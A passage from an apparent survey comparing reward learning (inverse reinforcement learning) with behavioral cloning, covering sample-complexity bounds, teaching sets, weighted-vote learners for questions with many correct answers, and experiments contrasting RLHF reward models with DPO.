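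Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, advise roboticists to ask whether the reward or the policy is the simpler description of the desired behavior. They expect it to be the policy in many manipulation tasks. The features that a manipulation reward would need are hard to extract from a scene, but a robot can often learn the distribution of the demonstrated movements and adapt it to the situation without a reward. They describe a knot-tying system that learned to map the situation directly to a trajectory.

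A driving policy can also be simple. Pomerleau's ALVINN connected a 30-by-32-unit image to 30 steering outputs through five hidden units, using about 4,950 connection weights. According to Osa and colleagues, the system drove across North America. A reward for the same task would have needed a way to find the road in the image before it could score anything.

For a four-legged robot choosing where to step, Osa and colleagues favor learning a reward over learning a policy. A reward that scores the stability of each foothold can guide the robot over new terrain, whereas a record of where the feet went is specific to the old terrain. More generally, they expect the reward to be the shorter description when behavior depends on planning far ahead. These are judgments from robotics practice and do not include counts of the demonstrations each approach needs. Osa and colleagues add that if the learner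 has only images of the demonstrator and no record of the movements, it is unclear how to clone the behavior, so inferring the goal makes sense even if the policy is more compact.

### A copier with well-chosen features

A cloner with the right features can need very few demonstrations. *On the Complexity of Teaching a Family of Linear Behavior Cloning Learners* (Bharti, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studies cloners that score each action by a weighted sum of features, w·φ(s, a), and take the action with the highest score. If a teacher demonstrates action a in state s, then w must satisfy w·(φ(s, a) − φ(s, b)) > 0 for every other action b. A reward learner gets nearly the same inequality, but with discounted feature totals over everything that follows the action in place of the features of the action itself.

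One of their examples is a game with six slots, each of which is empty or holds one of four kinds of diamond. The player should take the diamond with the most edges, or the rightmost of these if there are several. That makes 5⁶ − 1 = 15,624 possible boards. The learner has two features, the slot number and the number of edges, with weights w₁ and w₂. Two demonstrations teach it the rule for every board:

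1. The best diamond is in slot 1, and slot 6 holds one with a single edge fewer. The teacher takes slot 1, so w₂ > 5w₁. One extra edge is therefore worth more than the largest possible difference in position.

2. Two slots hold equally good diamonds. The teacher takes the one on the right, so w₁ > 0.

Bharti and colleagues prove exactly when a set of demonstrations is enough to teach every linear cloner whose weights fit the data. The demonstrations must cover all the extreme rays of the cone of feature differences. The other differences are sums of these and add nothing. With two features there are at most two extreme rays, so two demonstrations always suffice, however many states there are. In another example, a learner had to assemble code blocks that steer a turtle through a 5 by 5 maze, and the teaching set contained five demonstrations, one for each kind of block. Finding the smallest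 set is NP-hard in general when there are more than two actions, but a fast method finds a set whose size is within a factor of the smallest that grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions.

With three features there is no such limit. In *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023), an earlier version of this work, Bharti and colleagues describe a "polygon tower" with states numbered 2 to n. The correct action is the same in every state. The feature differences in state s point toward the corners of a regular polygon with s sides, so state 6 covers all the directions of states 2 and 3. A state is redundant if its number divides another state's number. Every state up to n/2 is redundant because its number divides its double, but the teacher has to demonstrate all the states above n/2. For n = 44, that is 22 of the 43 states.

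The policy in the tower has three parameters and the shortest description possible, but teaching it with certainty takes half the states. A reward learner would need just as many if every choice ended the task, because its discounted feature totals would equal the features and it would have the same inequalities to work from. A short reward therefore does not guarantee a small teaching set.

The diamond game favors cloning because the number of edges already measures what the player wants, so that feature provides most of the information a reward would. In a task with many steps, an action's value depends on where it leads, which simple features of the action may not capture. The discounted feature totals do capture it, and a reward learner is in effect a linear copier that uses these totals as its features.

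### A comparison on random problems

The IRL method SCIRL works this way. It estimates the demonstrator's discounted feature totals, fits a linear classifier to the demonstrated actions using these totals as features, and treats the resulting weights as a reward. *Learning from Demonstrations* (Piot, Geist and Pietquin, 2013) compares SCIRL and another IRL method, relative entropy IRL, with plain classification, which is behavioral cloning for a finite set of actions.

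They began with theory. If the classifier disagrees with the demonstrator in a fraction ε of cases, its expected loss in value is at most

2C‖R‖ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ‖R‖ is the largest absolute reward, and C is 1 if the training states come from the demonstrator's long-run behavior. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because a single wrong action can affect all later rewards, and the other because an error can occur at any step. The comparable bound for SCIRL also contains a classification error, but it adds a term for errors in the estimated feature totals and has a constant that may be larger than 1. Piot and colleagues concluded from this that, in theory, estimating a reward only adds errors.

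The bounds are weak evidence for that conclusion. With γ = 0.99, as in their experiments, an error rate of 1% gives a limit of 200‖R‖, which is the largest loss any policy could have. The SCIRL bound also measures how well the demonstrator does under the learned reward, rather than how well the learner does under the true one. Both bounds take the error rate as given, so they leave out how many demonstrations it takes to reach that rate, which is where a small class would help.

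For the experiments, Piot and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 50 to 100 states and 5 to 10 actions, where each action led to one of 2 to 5 possible next states. The learner saw one trajectory of an optimal demonstrator, between 50 and 500 steps long. They repeated this with 100 trajectories for each problem and length, and measured the share of the demonstrator's value that the learner lost, averaged over all starting states. They ran everything with three kinds of reward:

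| True reward | Original dynamics | Changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| A separate random value for every state-action pair | Classification did better as the trajectory grew | Classification still did better |
| Zero except for at most 2% of pairs | IRL did better | With enough data, IRL beat a perfect copy of the old policy |
| One random value per state, whatever the action | IRL did better still | IRL beat the perfect copy with less data |

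The conditions favored IRL. Both IRL methods planned with the exact dynamics, which the classifier never used, and relative entropy IRL also received 50 short trajectories of random behavior. The classifier stored a separate score for each action in each state, so it could not generalize to states that the demonstrated trajectory missed. The results therefore do not show how IRL would compare with a better cloner.

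The first row fits the argument about induced classes. If every state-action pair has its own reward, any policy can be optimal, so the reward class doesn't rule out any policies. Piot and colleagues add that an IRL method then needs a lot of data to estimate a meaningful reward, and that a wrong action loses little reward because the next states offer similar rewards.

The number of parameters does not explain the other two rows. In a problem with 80 states and 8 actions, the sparse reward has at most 12 nonzero values, while the state-only reward has 80, as many as a table listing one action per state. Yet IRL gained most from the state-only reward.

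Piot and colleagues explain IRL's advantage by how far ahead the agent has to look, though they acknowledge that they have no proof. When rewards are everywhere, the immediate reward largely determines the best action. When rewards are sparse or depend only on the state, a good action is one that leads to good states, and a classifier that treats each decision separately doesn't account for this. Their setup suggests a further reason, which is that the planner knew the dynamics perfectly. If the reward doesn't depend on the action, two actions in the same state can differ only in where they lead, so some of IRL's advantage must have come from knowing the dynamics and not from the simplicity of the reward.

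### When the dynamics change

For the last column of the table, Piot and colleagues altered each problem 50 times. Every action could still lead to the same states, but with different probabilities. They then compared the learners with the demonstrator's original policy, unchanged, which is the best that copying can achieve. When every pair had its own reward, the old policy remained nearly as good as the new optimum. With the other two kinds of reward, it fell much further short, and IRL did better by replanning with the reward it had already learned.

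A class of rewards is interchangeable with the list of its optimal policies only while the dynamics stay the same. If the dynamics change, the same rewards have a new set of optimal policies, and the old list may not contain any of them.

A reward that is good enough for the original task may need to be more accurate if the task changes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that if the dynamics and the discount factor stay fixed, a learned reward can give the correct difference in value between any two policies without being the true reward. Recovering the true reward matters when the dynamics or the discount factor changes.

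The forks show both effects. Suppose the traveler gets a bicycle that reduces the penalty for a detour of d steps from d to d/3. If the mud penalty m is 30.5, the detour is now better up to fork 91. A copier that still switches to the mud at fork 31 chooses the wrong path at 61 forks. The reward learner's two old demonstrations place m between 30 and 31, which is enough to plan the right action at 98 forks without a new demonstration. It is not enough at forks 91 and 92, where the right action depends on the exact value of m within that range. The exact value made no difference when the traveler was on foot.

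## Sample-size guarantees for small sets of rewards and small sets of policies

A learner that searches a small class needs few random demonstrations, and several theorems bound the number. The oldest bounds for reward learning depend on the number of features, not the number of states. Later theorems use the number of rewards or policies in the class, and they show that these two numbers can differ enormously when a task has several correct answers.

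### Counting features instead of states

Abbeel and Ng's loop uses the recordings only to estimate the demonstrator's discounted feature totals. The number of demonstrations it needs is therefore the number of trajectories it takes to estimate k averages. They assume a linear reward whose features lie between 0 and 1 and whose weights have absolute values that add up to at most 1. The learner has a planner and either the dynamics or a simulator. The trajectories are independent, and the demonstrator need not be optimal. Under these assumptions, the learned policy comes within ε of the demonstrator's value with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of trajectories m satisfies

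m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

The proof takes three steps:

1. Multiplied by 1 − γ, each feature total lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true average, puts the chance that one rescaled estimate is off by more than τ at 2exp(−2τ²m) or less.

2. The chance that at least one of the k estimates is off by more than τ is at most k times as large.

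3. If every feature total is within ε/(2√k) of the truth, the whole vector of totals is within ε/2 of the truth in ordinary distance. The loop can use up the other ε/2 by stopping slightly early. Setting τ = ε(1 − γ)/(2√k) and the total chance of failure to δ gives the bound.

Abbeel and Ng's grid has 16,384 cells and 64 features, and a grid with a billion cells and the same number of features would get the same bound. But the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, no policy on their grid can score more than 100. The formula requires about 402,000 trajectories to come within 5 points of the demonstrator with 95% confidence, whereas a few were enough in the experiment. The bound is more useful for showing what the number of trajectories depends on than for predicting that number.

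Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed the factor k in front of the logarithm. They also assume a linear reward, known dynamics and a planner, but their features lie between −1 and 1, and their weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The designer must therefore know whether each feature is good or bad, or else include both the feature and its negative. Their bound is

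m ≥ 2 / (ε′(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

where ε′ is ε/3 if the planning is exact and the trajectories are long enough. The value of a policy is now a weighted average of its feature totals, so the error in the value is never larger than the largest error in a single total. This avoids the √k in Abbeel and Ng's third step. For the 64-feature grid, whose weights happen to be non-negative and add up to 1, the requirement drops to about 56,500 trajectories. Doubling the number of features adds about 5,000, whereas it more than doubles Abbeel and Ng's figure. Syed and Schapire believe that the smaller count holds for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm too, in which case the gain comes from a better proof and not from a better learner.

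Syed and Schapire's learner handles the unknown weights in a new way, by playing a game against an opponent who picks the weights that make it look worst compared with the demonstrator. In each round it plans for the current weights, then shifts weight toward the features on which its policy does worse than the demonstrator's. Preparing for the worst case can make the learner better than the demonstrator. In a small driving simulator, one demonstrator drove slowly and hit 2.23 cars a second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced the 2.23 collisions, while Syed and Schapire's drove at medium speed and hit no cars. Knowledge built into a reward class can also replace demonstrations entirely. Syed and Schapire's method drove just as well without any, because the three features already encoded that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad.

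(If the learner has to estimate the dynamics from the same trajectories, the numbers of states and actions come back into Syed and Schapire's bound.)

Their result also applies to a finite list of rewards. Each reward on the list can be treated as its own feature, with all the weight on the true one. Then k is the number of rewards, and the number of demonstrations required grows with the logarithm of k. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes this connection and studies a setting simple enough to compare a small list of rewards with a small list of policies.

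### One question, many correct answers

In this setting, called a contextual bandit, the learner gets a question, gives one answer, and the task ends. A demonstration is a question paired with one correct answer. A reward scores each possible answer to each question, and in the basic version the score is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The value of a policy is then the share of questions it answers correctly. There are no dynamics to know, and planning means finding the highest-scoring answer.

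A question can have many correct answers. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a math problem, which can have millions of valid solutions that differ in method or only in wording. They are considering supervised fine-tuning, the training stage in which a language model learns from prompts paired with good responses. The learner needs to produce one correct answer, even if the demonstrator would have chosen a different one.

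They compare two assumptions about what the learner knows in advance:

- With a small reward class R, the true reward is one of |R| known candidates. The demonstrator can choose among the correct answers in any way at all.
- With a small policy class Π, the demonstrator's policy is one of |Π| known candidates, including the probability it gives to each answer. The true reward can be anything.

### How ties separate the two counts

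Suppose there are 100 questions with three correct answers each, and the learner already knows the true reward. If the demonstrator always gives the same answer to the same question, there are 3¹⁰⁰ optimal policies it could be following, and identifying the right one takes about 158 bits. If the demonstrator may also choose uniformly at random among two or three of the correct answers, there are seven options for each question, and identifying the policy takes about 281 bits. If it may choose among the correct answers with any probabilities, there are infinitely many optimal policies.

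These bits describe the demonstrator's habits, and a learner that only has to answer correctly doesn't need them. For the same reason, a reward class and its induced policy class are no longer interchangeable when answers tie. A policy learner that rules out every policy that would have answered differently from the demonstrator also rules out good ones. To avoid this, it would need information about which differences are harmless, and a reward of 0s and 1s contains exactly that information.

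Joshi and colleagues prove that a learner can always convert a set of policies into a set of rewards that is no larger. Each policy in Π is assigned an artificial reward, which scores an answer 1 if the policy ever gives that answer to that question and 0 otherwise. The true reward may not be in the new set, but this doesn't matter if the demonstrator is optimal. Every answer an optimal demonstrator ever gives is a best answer, so a learner that scores at least 1 − ε under the demonstrator's artificial reward loses at most ε under the true one.

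Any guarantee for small reward classes therefore also applies to small policy classes of the same size, as long as the demonstrator is optimal. The converse is false. If the class contains only one reward, under which both possible answers to every question are correct, a learner can score perfectly without any demonstrations. But suppose the demonstrator chose one answer to each question in advance by tossing a coin, and questions are drawn uniformly from a pool of 2m. After m demonstrations, at least half of the pool is still new, and nothing in the data indicates how the demonstrator would answer those questions. Joshi and colleagues conclude that assuming a small reward class is strictly weaker than assuming a small policy class, meaning that it holds in more cases.

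The argument depends on the demonstrator being optimal. If the demonstrator gives a correct answer 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, the resulting artificial reward scores both answers 1. A learner that always gave the wrong answer would have a perfect score under this reward but a true value of zero.

### Maximum likelihood over a small policy class

The usual way to use a small policy class is maximum likelihood: choose the policy that gives the demonstrated answers the highest combined probability. Supervised fine-tuning does this when it minimizes log-loss. Building on work by Foster and colleagues, Joshi and colleagues show that if the demonstrator is optimal and belongs to Π, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen policy loses at most

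6 ln(2|Π|/δ) / m

in value after m demonstrations. For 1,024 policies, 95% confidence and a permitted loss of 5%, this takes about 1,275 demonstrations. For about a million policies, it takes about 2,100. If the demonstrator is not optimal, the general bound on the loss is the square root of the same expression, and the 1,275 becomes about 25,500.

The guarantee relies on cloning. The proof shows that the learned distribution of answers gets close to the demonstrator's, and that policies with similar distributions have similar values. This approach is reasonable when the policy class is small, but when several answers tie for the highest reward, the class of optimal policies can be infinite even if there are only two rewards. The bound then gives no guarantee, and maximum likelihood can fail.

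### Two rewards that defeat maximum likelihood

Suppose every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and the learner considers two rewards. Under the strict reward, 0 is always the only correct answer, and under the lenient reward, both answers are always correct. The strict reward is the true one, so the demonstrator always answers 0.

No number of demonstrations can exclude the lenient reward, since 0 is correct under it too. Suppose the learner maximizes likelihood over all policies that are optimal for either reward. The likelihood depends only on a policy's answers to the questions in the data, so any policy that answers 0 to all of them attains the maximum. One such policy answers 1 to every other question. With 1,000 demonstrations from a pool of 100,000 equally likely questions, that policy is right at most 1% of the time. The same problem occurs with a larger data set if the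 pool is large enough.

Other policies with the same likelihood do well, including "always answer 0", but likelihood gives no reason to prefer them. A reward learner that picks any reward consistent with the data and plans for it can fail in the same way, because it may pick the lenient reward and answer 1. So in tasks with ties, this method can fail even when the class contains just two rewards.

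Allowing only one policy for each reward, such as the policy that chooses evenly among all the correct answers, makes the policy class as small as the reward class. But the class may then not contain the demonstrator, and maximum likelihood can fail, as a second example shows. Suppose there is one question, and the demonstrator always answers y. Under reward A, y and 99 other answers are correct. Under reward B, the true one, y is correct along with 100 answers that are wrong under A. Each demonstration has probability 1/100 under A's policy and 1/101 under B's, so maximum likelihood always selects A, and more demonstrations only increase A's likelihood relative to B's. A's policy answers y 1% of the time and is wrong the other 99%, although repeating the demonstrated answer would always be right.

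### Letting the rewards vote

Both examples have a safe answer, one that is correct under every reward that the demonstrations have not contradicted. This suggests choosing answers by a plain majority vote among the rewards. A reward allows an answer if it scores that answer 1. The learner discards every reward that the demonstrations contradict, then gives the answer that the most remaining rewards allow. In the example with the strict and lenient rewards, two rewards allow 0 and one allows 1, so the learner answers 0 from the start and never makes a mistake.

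To count errors in general, Joshi and colleagues have the learner answer questions one at a time and see a demonstration for each question after answering it. The learner is never told whether its answer was right, and it can't infer a mistake when the demonstration differs, because both answers may be correct.

If some answer is allowed by every remaining reward, the majority vote picks such an answer and cannot be wrong. A mistake is therefore possible only when no answer is allowed by all of them, and the demonstration then rules out at least one reward. The true reward is never ruled out, so there can be at most |R| − 1 mistakes.

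That is a poor guarantee, and the vote can do almost that badly. Joshi and colleagues construct a class in which, on every question, the true reward allows only the answer 1 and every other reward allows 0. Each question has its own pair of rewards that rule out 1 on that question and allow it everywhere else. With 1,024 rewards there are 511 questions. On each question, every remaining reward except the true one allows 0, and every remaining reward except that question's pair allows 1, so 0 wins by one vote. The demonstration then eliminates only that pair, and the learner is wrong on all 511 questions.

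In ordinary classification, where each question has one correct answer, the same vote makes at most log₂|R| mistakes. Each mistake means that at least half of the candidates were wrong, and the correct label eliminates all of them. But a reward can allow both the wrong answer and the demonstrated one, in which case the demonstration does not eliminate it.

### A learner with at most ten mistakes

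Joshi and colleagues fix this by giving the votes weights. Every reward starts with weight 1, and for each question the learner does the following:

1. For every possible answer, add up the weights of the rewards that allow it. Give the answer with the largest total.

2. Look at the demonstration. Set the weight of every reward that rules out the demonstrated answer to zero, permanently.

3. Double the weight of every reward that allows the demonstrated answer but rules out the answer the learner gave. Leave the other weights alone.

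In step 3, the learner doubles the weights of the rewards under which its answer would have failed, even though it doesn't know whether the answer was wrong. This gives those rewards more influence, so the learner cannot keep failing under any one of them for long.

To prove that this works, we divide the rewards' total weight into four parts after the learner has answered. A is the weight of the rewards that allow both the learner's answer and the demonstrated one, B is the weight of those that allow only the demonstrated answer, C of those that allow only the learner's, and D of those that allow neither.

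The learner chose the answer with the largest total, so A + C ≥ A + B, which means C ≥ B. The update removes C and D and doubles B. The new total is A + 2B, which is at most A + B + C and therefore no more than the old total. The total weight therefore starts at |R| and never increases.

Now consider the true reward. The demonstrations are correct, so its weight never becomes zero. Whenever the learner makes a mistake, the true reward allows the demonstrated answer and rules out the learner's, so its weight doubles. After M mistakes its weight is at least 2ᴹ, and it cannot exceed the total. Hence 2ᴹ ≤ |R|, which means

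M ≤ log₂|R|

With 1,024 rewards, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes, no matter how many questions it sees or in what order. The limit does not depend on the number of possible answers or on how many of them are correct.

The class that defeated the majority vote shows the doubling at work:

| Question | Total weight for 0 | Total weight for 1 | Learner's answer | Weight of the true reward afterwards |
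|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,022 | 0, wrong | 2 |
| 2 | 1,021 | 1,021 | 0 if the tie falls that way, wrong | 4 |
| 3 | 1,019 | 1,021 | 1, right | 4 |

From the third question on, the learner is always right, so it makes at most two mistakes where the majority vote makes 511.

### From mistakes to demonstrations

A limit on mistakes in a sequence also limits how many random demonstrations the learner needs. The learner goes through m demonstrations once and saves the policy it used on each question. To answer a new question, it picks one of the m saved policies at random. Each policy was saved before the learner saw the answer to a randomly drawn question, so its chance of a mistake on that question equals its error rate on new questions. The expected error rates add up to at most log₂|R|, the limit on mistakes, so the expected error rate of the random mixture is at most log₂|R|/m,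 or 5% for 1,024 rewards and 200 demonstrations.

Joshi and colleagues also prove a version with a stated confidence, in which the loss is at most (16 log|R| + 12 log(2/δ))/m. The constants are larger, but the number of demonstrations needed is still of order log|R|/ε. Because any policy class converts into a reward class no larger, the same learner also achieves order log|Π|/ε for a small policy class. With an optimal demonstrator, and leaving out the confidence term, the comparison is as follows:

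| Learner | Small policy class | Small reward class |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Order log\|Π\|/ε | Can fail with any number of demonstrations |
| Weighted vote | Order log\|Π\|/ε | Order log\|R\|/ε |

This supports the old argument about rewards and policies, since a small reward class can make learning possible from a few demonstrations when cloning fails. But the learner doesn't succeed by identifying the reward. In the example with the strict and lenient rewards, it answers perfectly even though the two remain impossible to tell apart. Its weights reflect where it has been at risk of failing, and its final policy need not be optimal for any single reward in the class. Joshi and colleagues distinguish this kind of hedging from IRL in the strict sense, and they classify Abbeel and Ng's loop and Syed and Schapire's algorithm as hedging.

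### Imperfect demonstrators and several answers

An imperfect demonstrator sometimes gives answers that the true reward scores badly, so the learner can no longer discard a reward after one contradiction. Joshi and colleagues use a softer update for this case, which also handles scores between 0 and 1. It lowers a reward's weight in line with how far the demonstrated answer falls short of the best one under that reward, and raises it in line with how far the learner's own answer falls short. If Δ is the true gap between the demonstrator's value and the best possible value, the learner's loss relative to the demonstrator is of order

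√(Δ log|R| / m) + log|R| / m

When Δ is zero, the square root vanishes and order log|R|/ε demonstrations are enough. When Δ is large, the square root dominates, and the number rises to order log|R|/ε². Halving the permitted loss then takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) proves that a learner giving one answer cannot avoid this slower rate in general. The paper's example has one question and two possible answers. Only one answer is correct, and the demonstrator gives it with probability ½ + 2ε. With ε = 0.01, the demonstrator is right 52% of the time. A learner that guesses at random is right 50% of the time, which is 2 percentage points below the demonstrator. The permitted loss is only 1 point, so the learner has to work out which answer the demonstrator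 slightly favors.

The share of a's among m demonstrations typically varies by about 0.5/√m by chance. For a lead of 2 percentage points to be twice that variation, m has to be 2,500. With ε = 0.001, the lead shrinks to 0.2 points and m has to be 250,000. The number of demonstrations needed therefore grows as 1/ε², even with only two candidate rewards.

A learner that may give two answers can offer both a and b. One of them is always correct, so it needs no demonstrations. Chakraborty and Ma show that the improvement is general. If the learner may give k answers, with k at least 2, and its score is that of the best one, then

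(3 ln|R| / ln k + 3 ln(1/δ) + 1) / ε

demonstrations are enough, however bad the demonstrator is. For 1,024 rewards, a permitted loss of 1% and 95% confidence, this is about 4,000 demonstrations with two answers and about 1,600 with 32. Apart from constant factors, no learner can do better in the worst case.

Their learner chooses its answers one at a time, each time picking the answer that adds the most weight from rewards that the earlier answers failed to satisfy. It multiplies a reward's weight by 1 + k/4 if the demonstrated answer beats all k of the learner's answers under that reward, and by ¾ if the learner's best answer beats the demonstrated one. For scores between 0 and 1, it keeps a separate weight for each of several score levels. No weight ever reaches zero, because a bad demonstration doesn't rule out any reward as the true one.

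Going from one answer to two improves the rate from 1/ε² to 1/ε, while adding further answers reduces the dependence on the size of the reward class. Joshi and colleagues had already found the second effect for optimal demonstrators, where k answers lower the limit on mistakes from log₂|R| to logₖ₊₁|R|. For 1,024 rewards and three answers, the limit drops from 10 to 5. Chakraborty and Ma prove that if a single learned policy has to match the demonstrator under every reward in the class, the 1/ε rate still holds, but the benefit of further answers can disappear when ε is small compared with 1/k.

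The improvement also relies on someone picking out the best answer. In the two-answer example, the learner hands over both a and b and leaves the recipient to tell them apart. That is reasonable for programs that a user can test or proofs that a machine can check, but much less so for medical advice. Chakraborty and Ma leave open how much an unreliable choice among the answers would worsen the results.

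### Where the guarantees stop

These sample sizes apply only to new questions from the same distribution as the training questions, whereas the old argument also covered situations unlike any in the recordings. Suppose two rewards allow the same answers to every algebra question but have no correct answer in common on any geometry question. After any number of algebra questions, both rewards can still have the same weight, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a geometry test. The limit of log₂|R| mistakes holds for questions in any order, including a sudden switch to geometry, but only if the learner sees a correct demonstration after each answer.

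The setting also involves just one decision, but Joshi and colleagues extend their results to longer tasks without randomness by treating a whole sequence of actions as one answer. Writing a text word by word is one such task. The number of possible answers becomes enormous, but the bound doesn't depend on it. When chance affects what happens after each action, a fixed sequence is no longer an adequate plan, and long tasks create further difficulties for both cloning and reward learning.

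The counts assume a finite class that contains the true reward. In *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026) extend the analysis of single answers to infinite classes by replacing the logarithm of the class size with a dimension based on the longest run of mistakes that an opponent can force. They also consider a true reward outside the class, counting the learner's mistakes beyond the number of questions on which the closest candidate has the wrong set of correct answers. This excess can grow in proportion to the number of questions, even with only three candidates. Joshi and colleagues' guarantee for arbitrary demonstrations is consistent with this result because they score the learner by a reward in the class. Pour and colleagues object that the reward that best fits the demonstrations may also allow many wrong answers.

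The most serious practical obstacle is computation. Joshi and colleagues suggest treating the reward class as all the settings of a neural network that scores answers. With N parameters of 32 bits each, log₂|R| is at most 32N, so the learner makes at most 32,000 mistakes for a tiny network with 1,000 parameters. But the learner as described must store a separate weight for each of up to 2³²⁰⁰⁰ rewards and search all possible answers for the one with the largest total weight. Chakraborty and Ma's learner also needs an exact search, and they do not know whether an approximate one would keep the guarantee. Joshi and colleagues expect that simplified versions of their learner could be practical, but leave open whether these would do better than maximum likelihood at fine-tuning a language model.

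## Reward models and policies of equal size in language-model training

The guarantees so far favor a learner that searches a small class. Language models are a hard case for this argument because developers often build the reward model and the policy from the same network and train both on the same data, so neither class is smaller. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) found that learning a reward usually still helped in this situation. They used preference data, where each item is a prompt with two answers and a mark for the better one, but they extend the reasoning to demonstrations. Their explanation builds on Ng and Russell's original case for IRL.

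### Two routes from preferences to a policy

A language model is a policy. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the dynamics append that token to the text. These dynamics are known whether we learn a reward or a policy, so learning a reward doesn't have the advantage it had in Piot and colleagues' random problems.

A reward model takes a prompt with a complete answer and returns one score. Developers usually make one by replacing the last layer of a language model. They fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. Developers then use reinforcement learning to find a policy whose answers score well. This procedure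 is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model. It scores each answer by its log-probability under the policy, relative to the starting model, and puts this score into the same formula. Fitting the formula adjusts the policy directly, so DPO learns from preferences in roughly the way behavioral cloning learns from demonstrations.

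### Why the detour should make no difference

Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes give the same policy under ideal conditions. Optimization must be exact, and the reward class must contain exactly the scores that policies in the policy class can express as log-probabilities. The reinforcement learning step maximizes the expected score plus entropy, a bonus for spreading probability over many answers. Leaving out the starting model, the proof goes as follows:

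1. Both routes fit the same formula to the same data over the same set of scoring functions. The best reward is therefore the log-probability under the best directly fitted policy: r̂(y) = log π̂(y) for every answer y.

2. With the entropy bonus, the best policy for r̂ gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r̂(y)).

3. Since exp(log π̂(y)) = π̂(y), reinforcement learning returns the policy that the direct route had already found.

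Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and raters prefer A three times out of four. The reward model scores A higher than B by ln 3 ≈ 1.10 points, and reinforcement learning converts that difference into probabilities of 75% for A and 25% for B. Training the policy directly on the raters' preferences gives the same probabilities without a separate reward model.

The result holds for any amount of data. A version that includes the starting model holds if the policy class contains the best of all possible policies. For demonstrations, Swamy and colleagues analyze a variant of SPIN, a method that treats demonstrated answers as preferred and the model's own answers as rejected. On average, the variant makes exactly the same updates as supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioral cloning for language models.

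Information theory supports the same conclusion. By the data-processing inequality, no calculation on a data set can add information to it. A reward model is calculated from human preferences, and using it to score new answers produces no new human judgments, so training a policy through a reward model can lose information from the preference data but cannot add any.

### The reward route won anyway

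Swamy and colleagues tested this on summaries of forum posts, using the Pythia family of language models. They fine-tuned each model on human-written summaries, then used the same set of about 93,000 preference pairs for both routes. One route applied DPO directly to these pairs. The other used them to train a reward model, which started from the same fine-tuned network as the policy, with one layer added. Instead of running full reinforcement learning, they then sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and applied DPO to the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries. Both routes used the same loss and settings, and only the training pairs differed.

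GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones. The conference submission of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates over three training seeds:

| Training after fine-tuning | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the human preferences | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Two passes of the same DPO | 52.2% | not reported |
| Reward model, from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
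| Reward model, from the DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

When both methods started from the same model, the one that used a reward model led by about 6 points. On the smaller model, a second pass of DPO gained 2.5 points, whereas a round with the reward model gained 9.6 without any new human judgments. The number of policy training steps therefore doesn't explain the lead, although the reward-model method used more computation overall because it also trained the reward model and generated the summaries.

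Swamy and colleagues conclude in the abstract of the published version that the reward route needs less data, but they did not measure the saving directly. In the 2025 preprint, they compare the two routes on smaller and smaller fractions of the preferences and find a gap of 10 to 12 points throughout, wider than the gap in the table. Calculating how many examples the reward route saves would require knowing how much data DPO needs to catch up. They expect the gap to disappear with unlimited data, but suspect that closing it would take far more than the available training set.

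### Five other explanations

Here, the feedback on the policy's own answers comes from a reward model trained on a fixed data set, and in principle one could compute the best policy from that model without sampling at all. This weakens the idea that feedback on the policy's own answers is more useful than feedback on the fixed data. The argument is theoretical, however, and doesn't rule out a practical benefit.

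DPO may also fail to keep the policy close to the starting model when the preferences don't cover all the answers that the policy can produce. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap, but they cite experiments in which adding an explicit penalty to DPO did not close it. All the runs in the table also used the same form of penalty. Relatedly, Shenfeld et al. (2026) find in *RL's Razor* that, among the many solutions to a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own samples favors those closest to the original model, whereas supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far from it.

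Nearly tripling the number of posts raised the win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6% on the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% on the larger one. These small gains are evidence against the further possibility that extra samples make good parameters easier to find, just as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku quicker to solve even when they are redundant.

Reward models might also make better use of varied data. To test this, Swamy and colleagues replaced the human preferences with a narrower set, in which all the summaries came from the fine-tuned model and GPT-4o picked the winners. A round of training with the reward model still raised the DPO policy from 56.8% to 65.2%. But when training with the reward model started from the fine-tuned model, it reached only 58.8%, so its lead over DPO fell from 6.4 points to 2.0. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the reward model was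 relabeling the same kind of samples that GPT-4o had already labeled. Still, the smaller lead means that better use of varied data could be part of the explanation.

The last rival explanation, that reward models generalize better to unfamiliar answers, does not show why the reward was easier to learn in the first place. Reward models were better than DPO policies at picking the best of up to 25 sampled summaries, but they were already better at predicting held-out preferences between familiar kinds of answers.

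### Simple rewards inside a large network

Swamy and colleagues prefer an explanation based on the gap between generation and verification. Checking an answer is often simpler than producing one, as in the tasks built from 3-SAT, and a reward model only has to check the answers that a policy has to produce.

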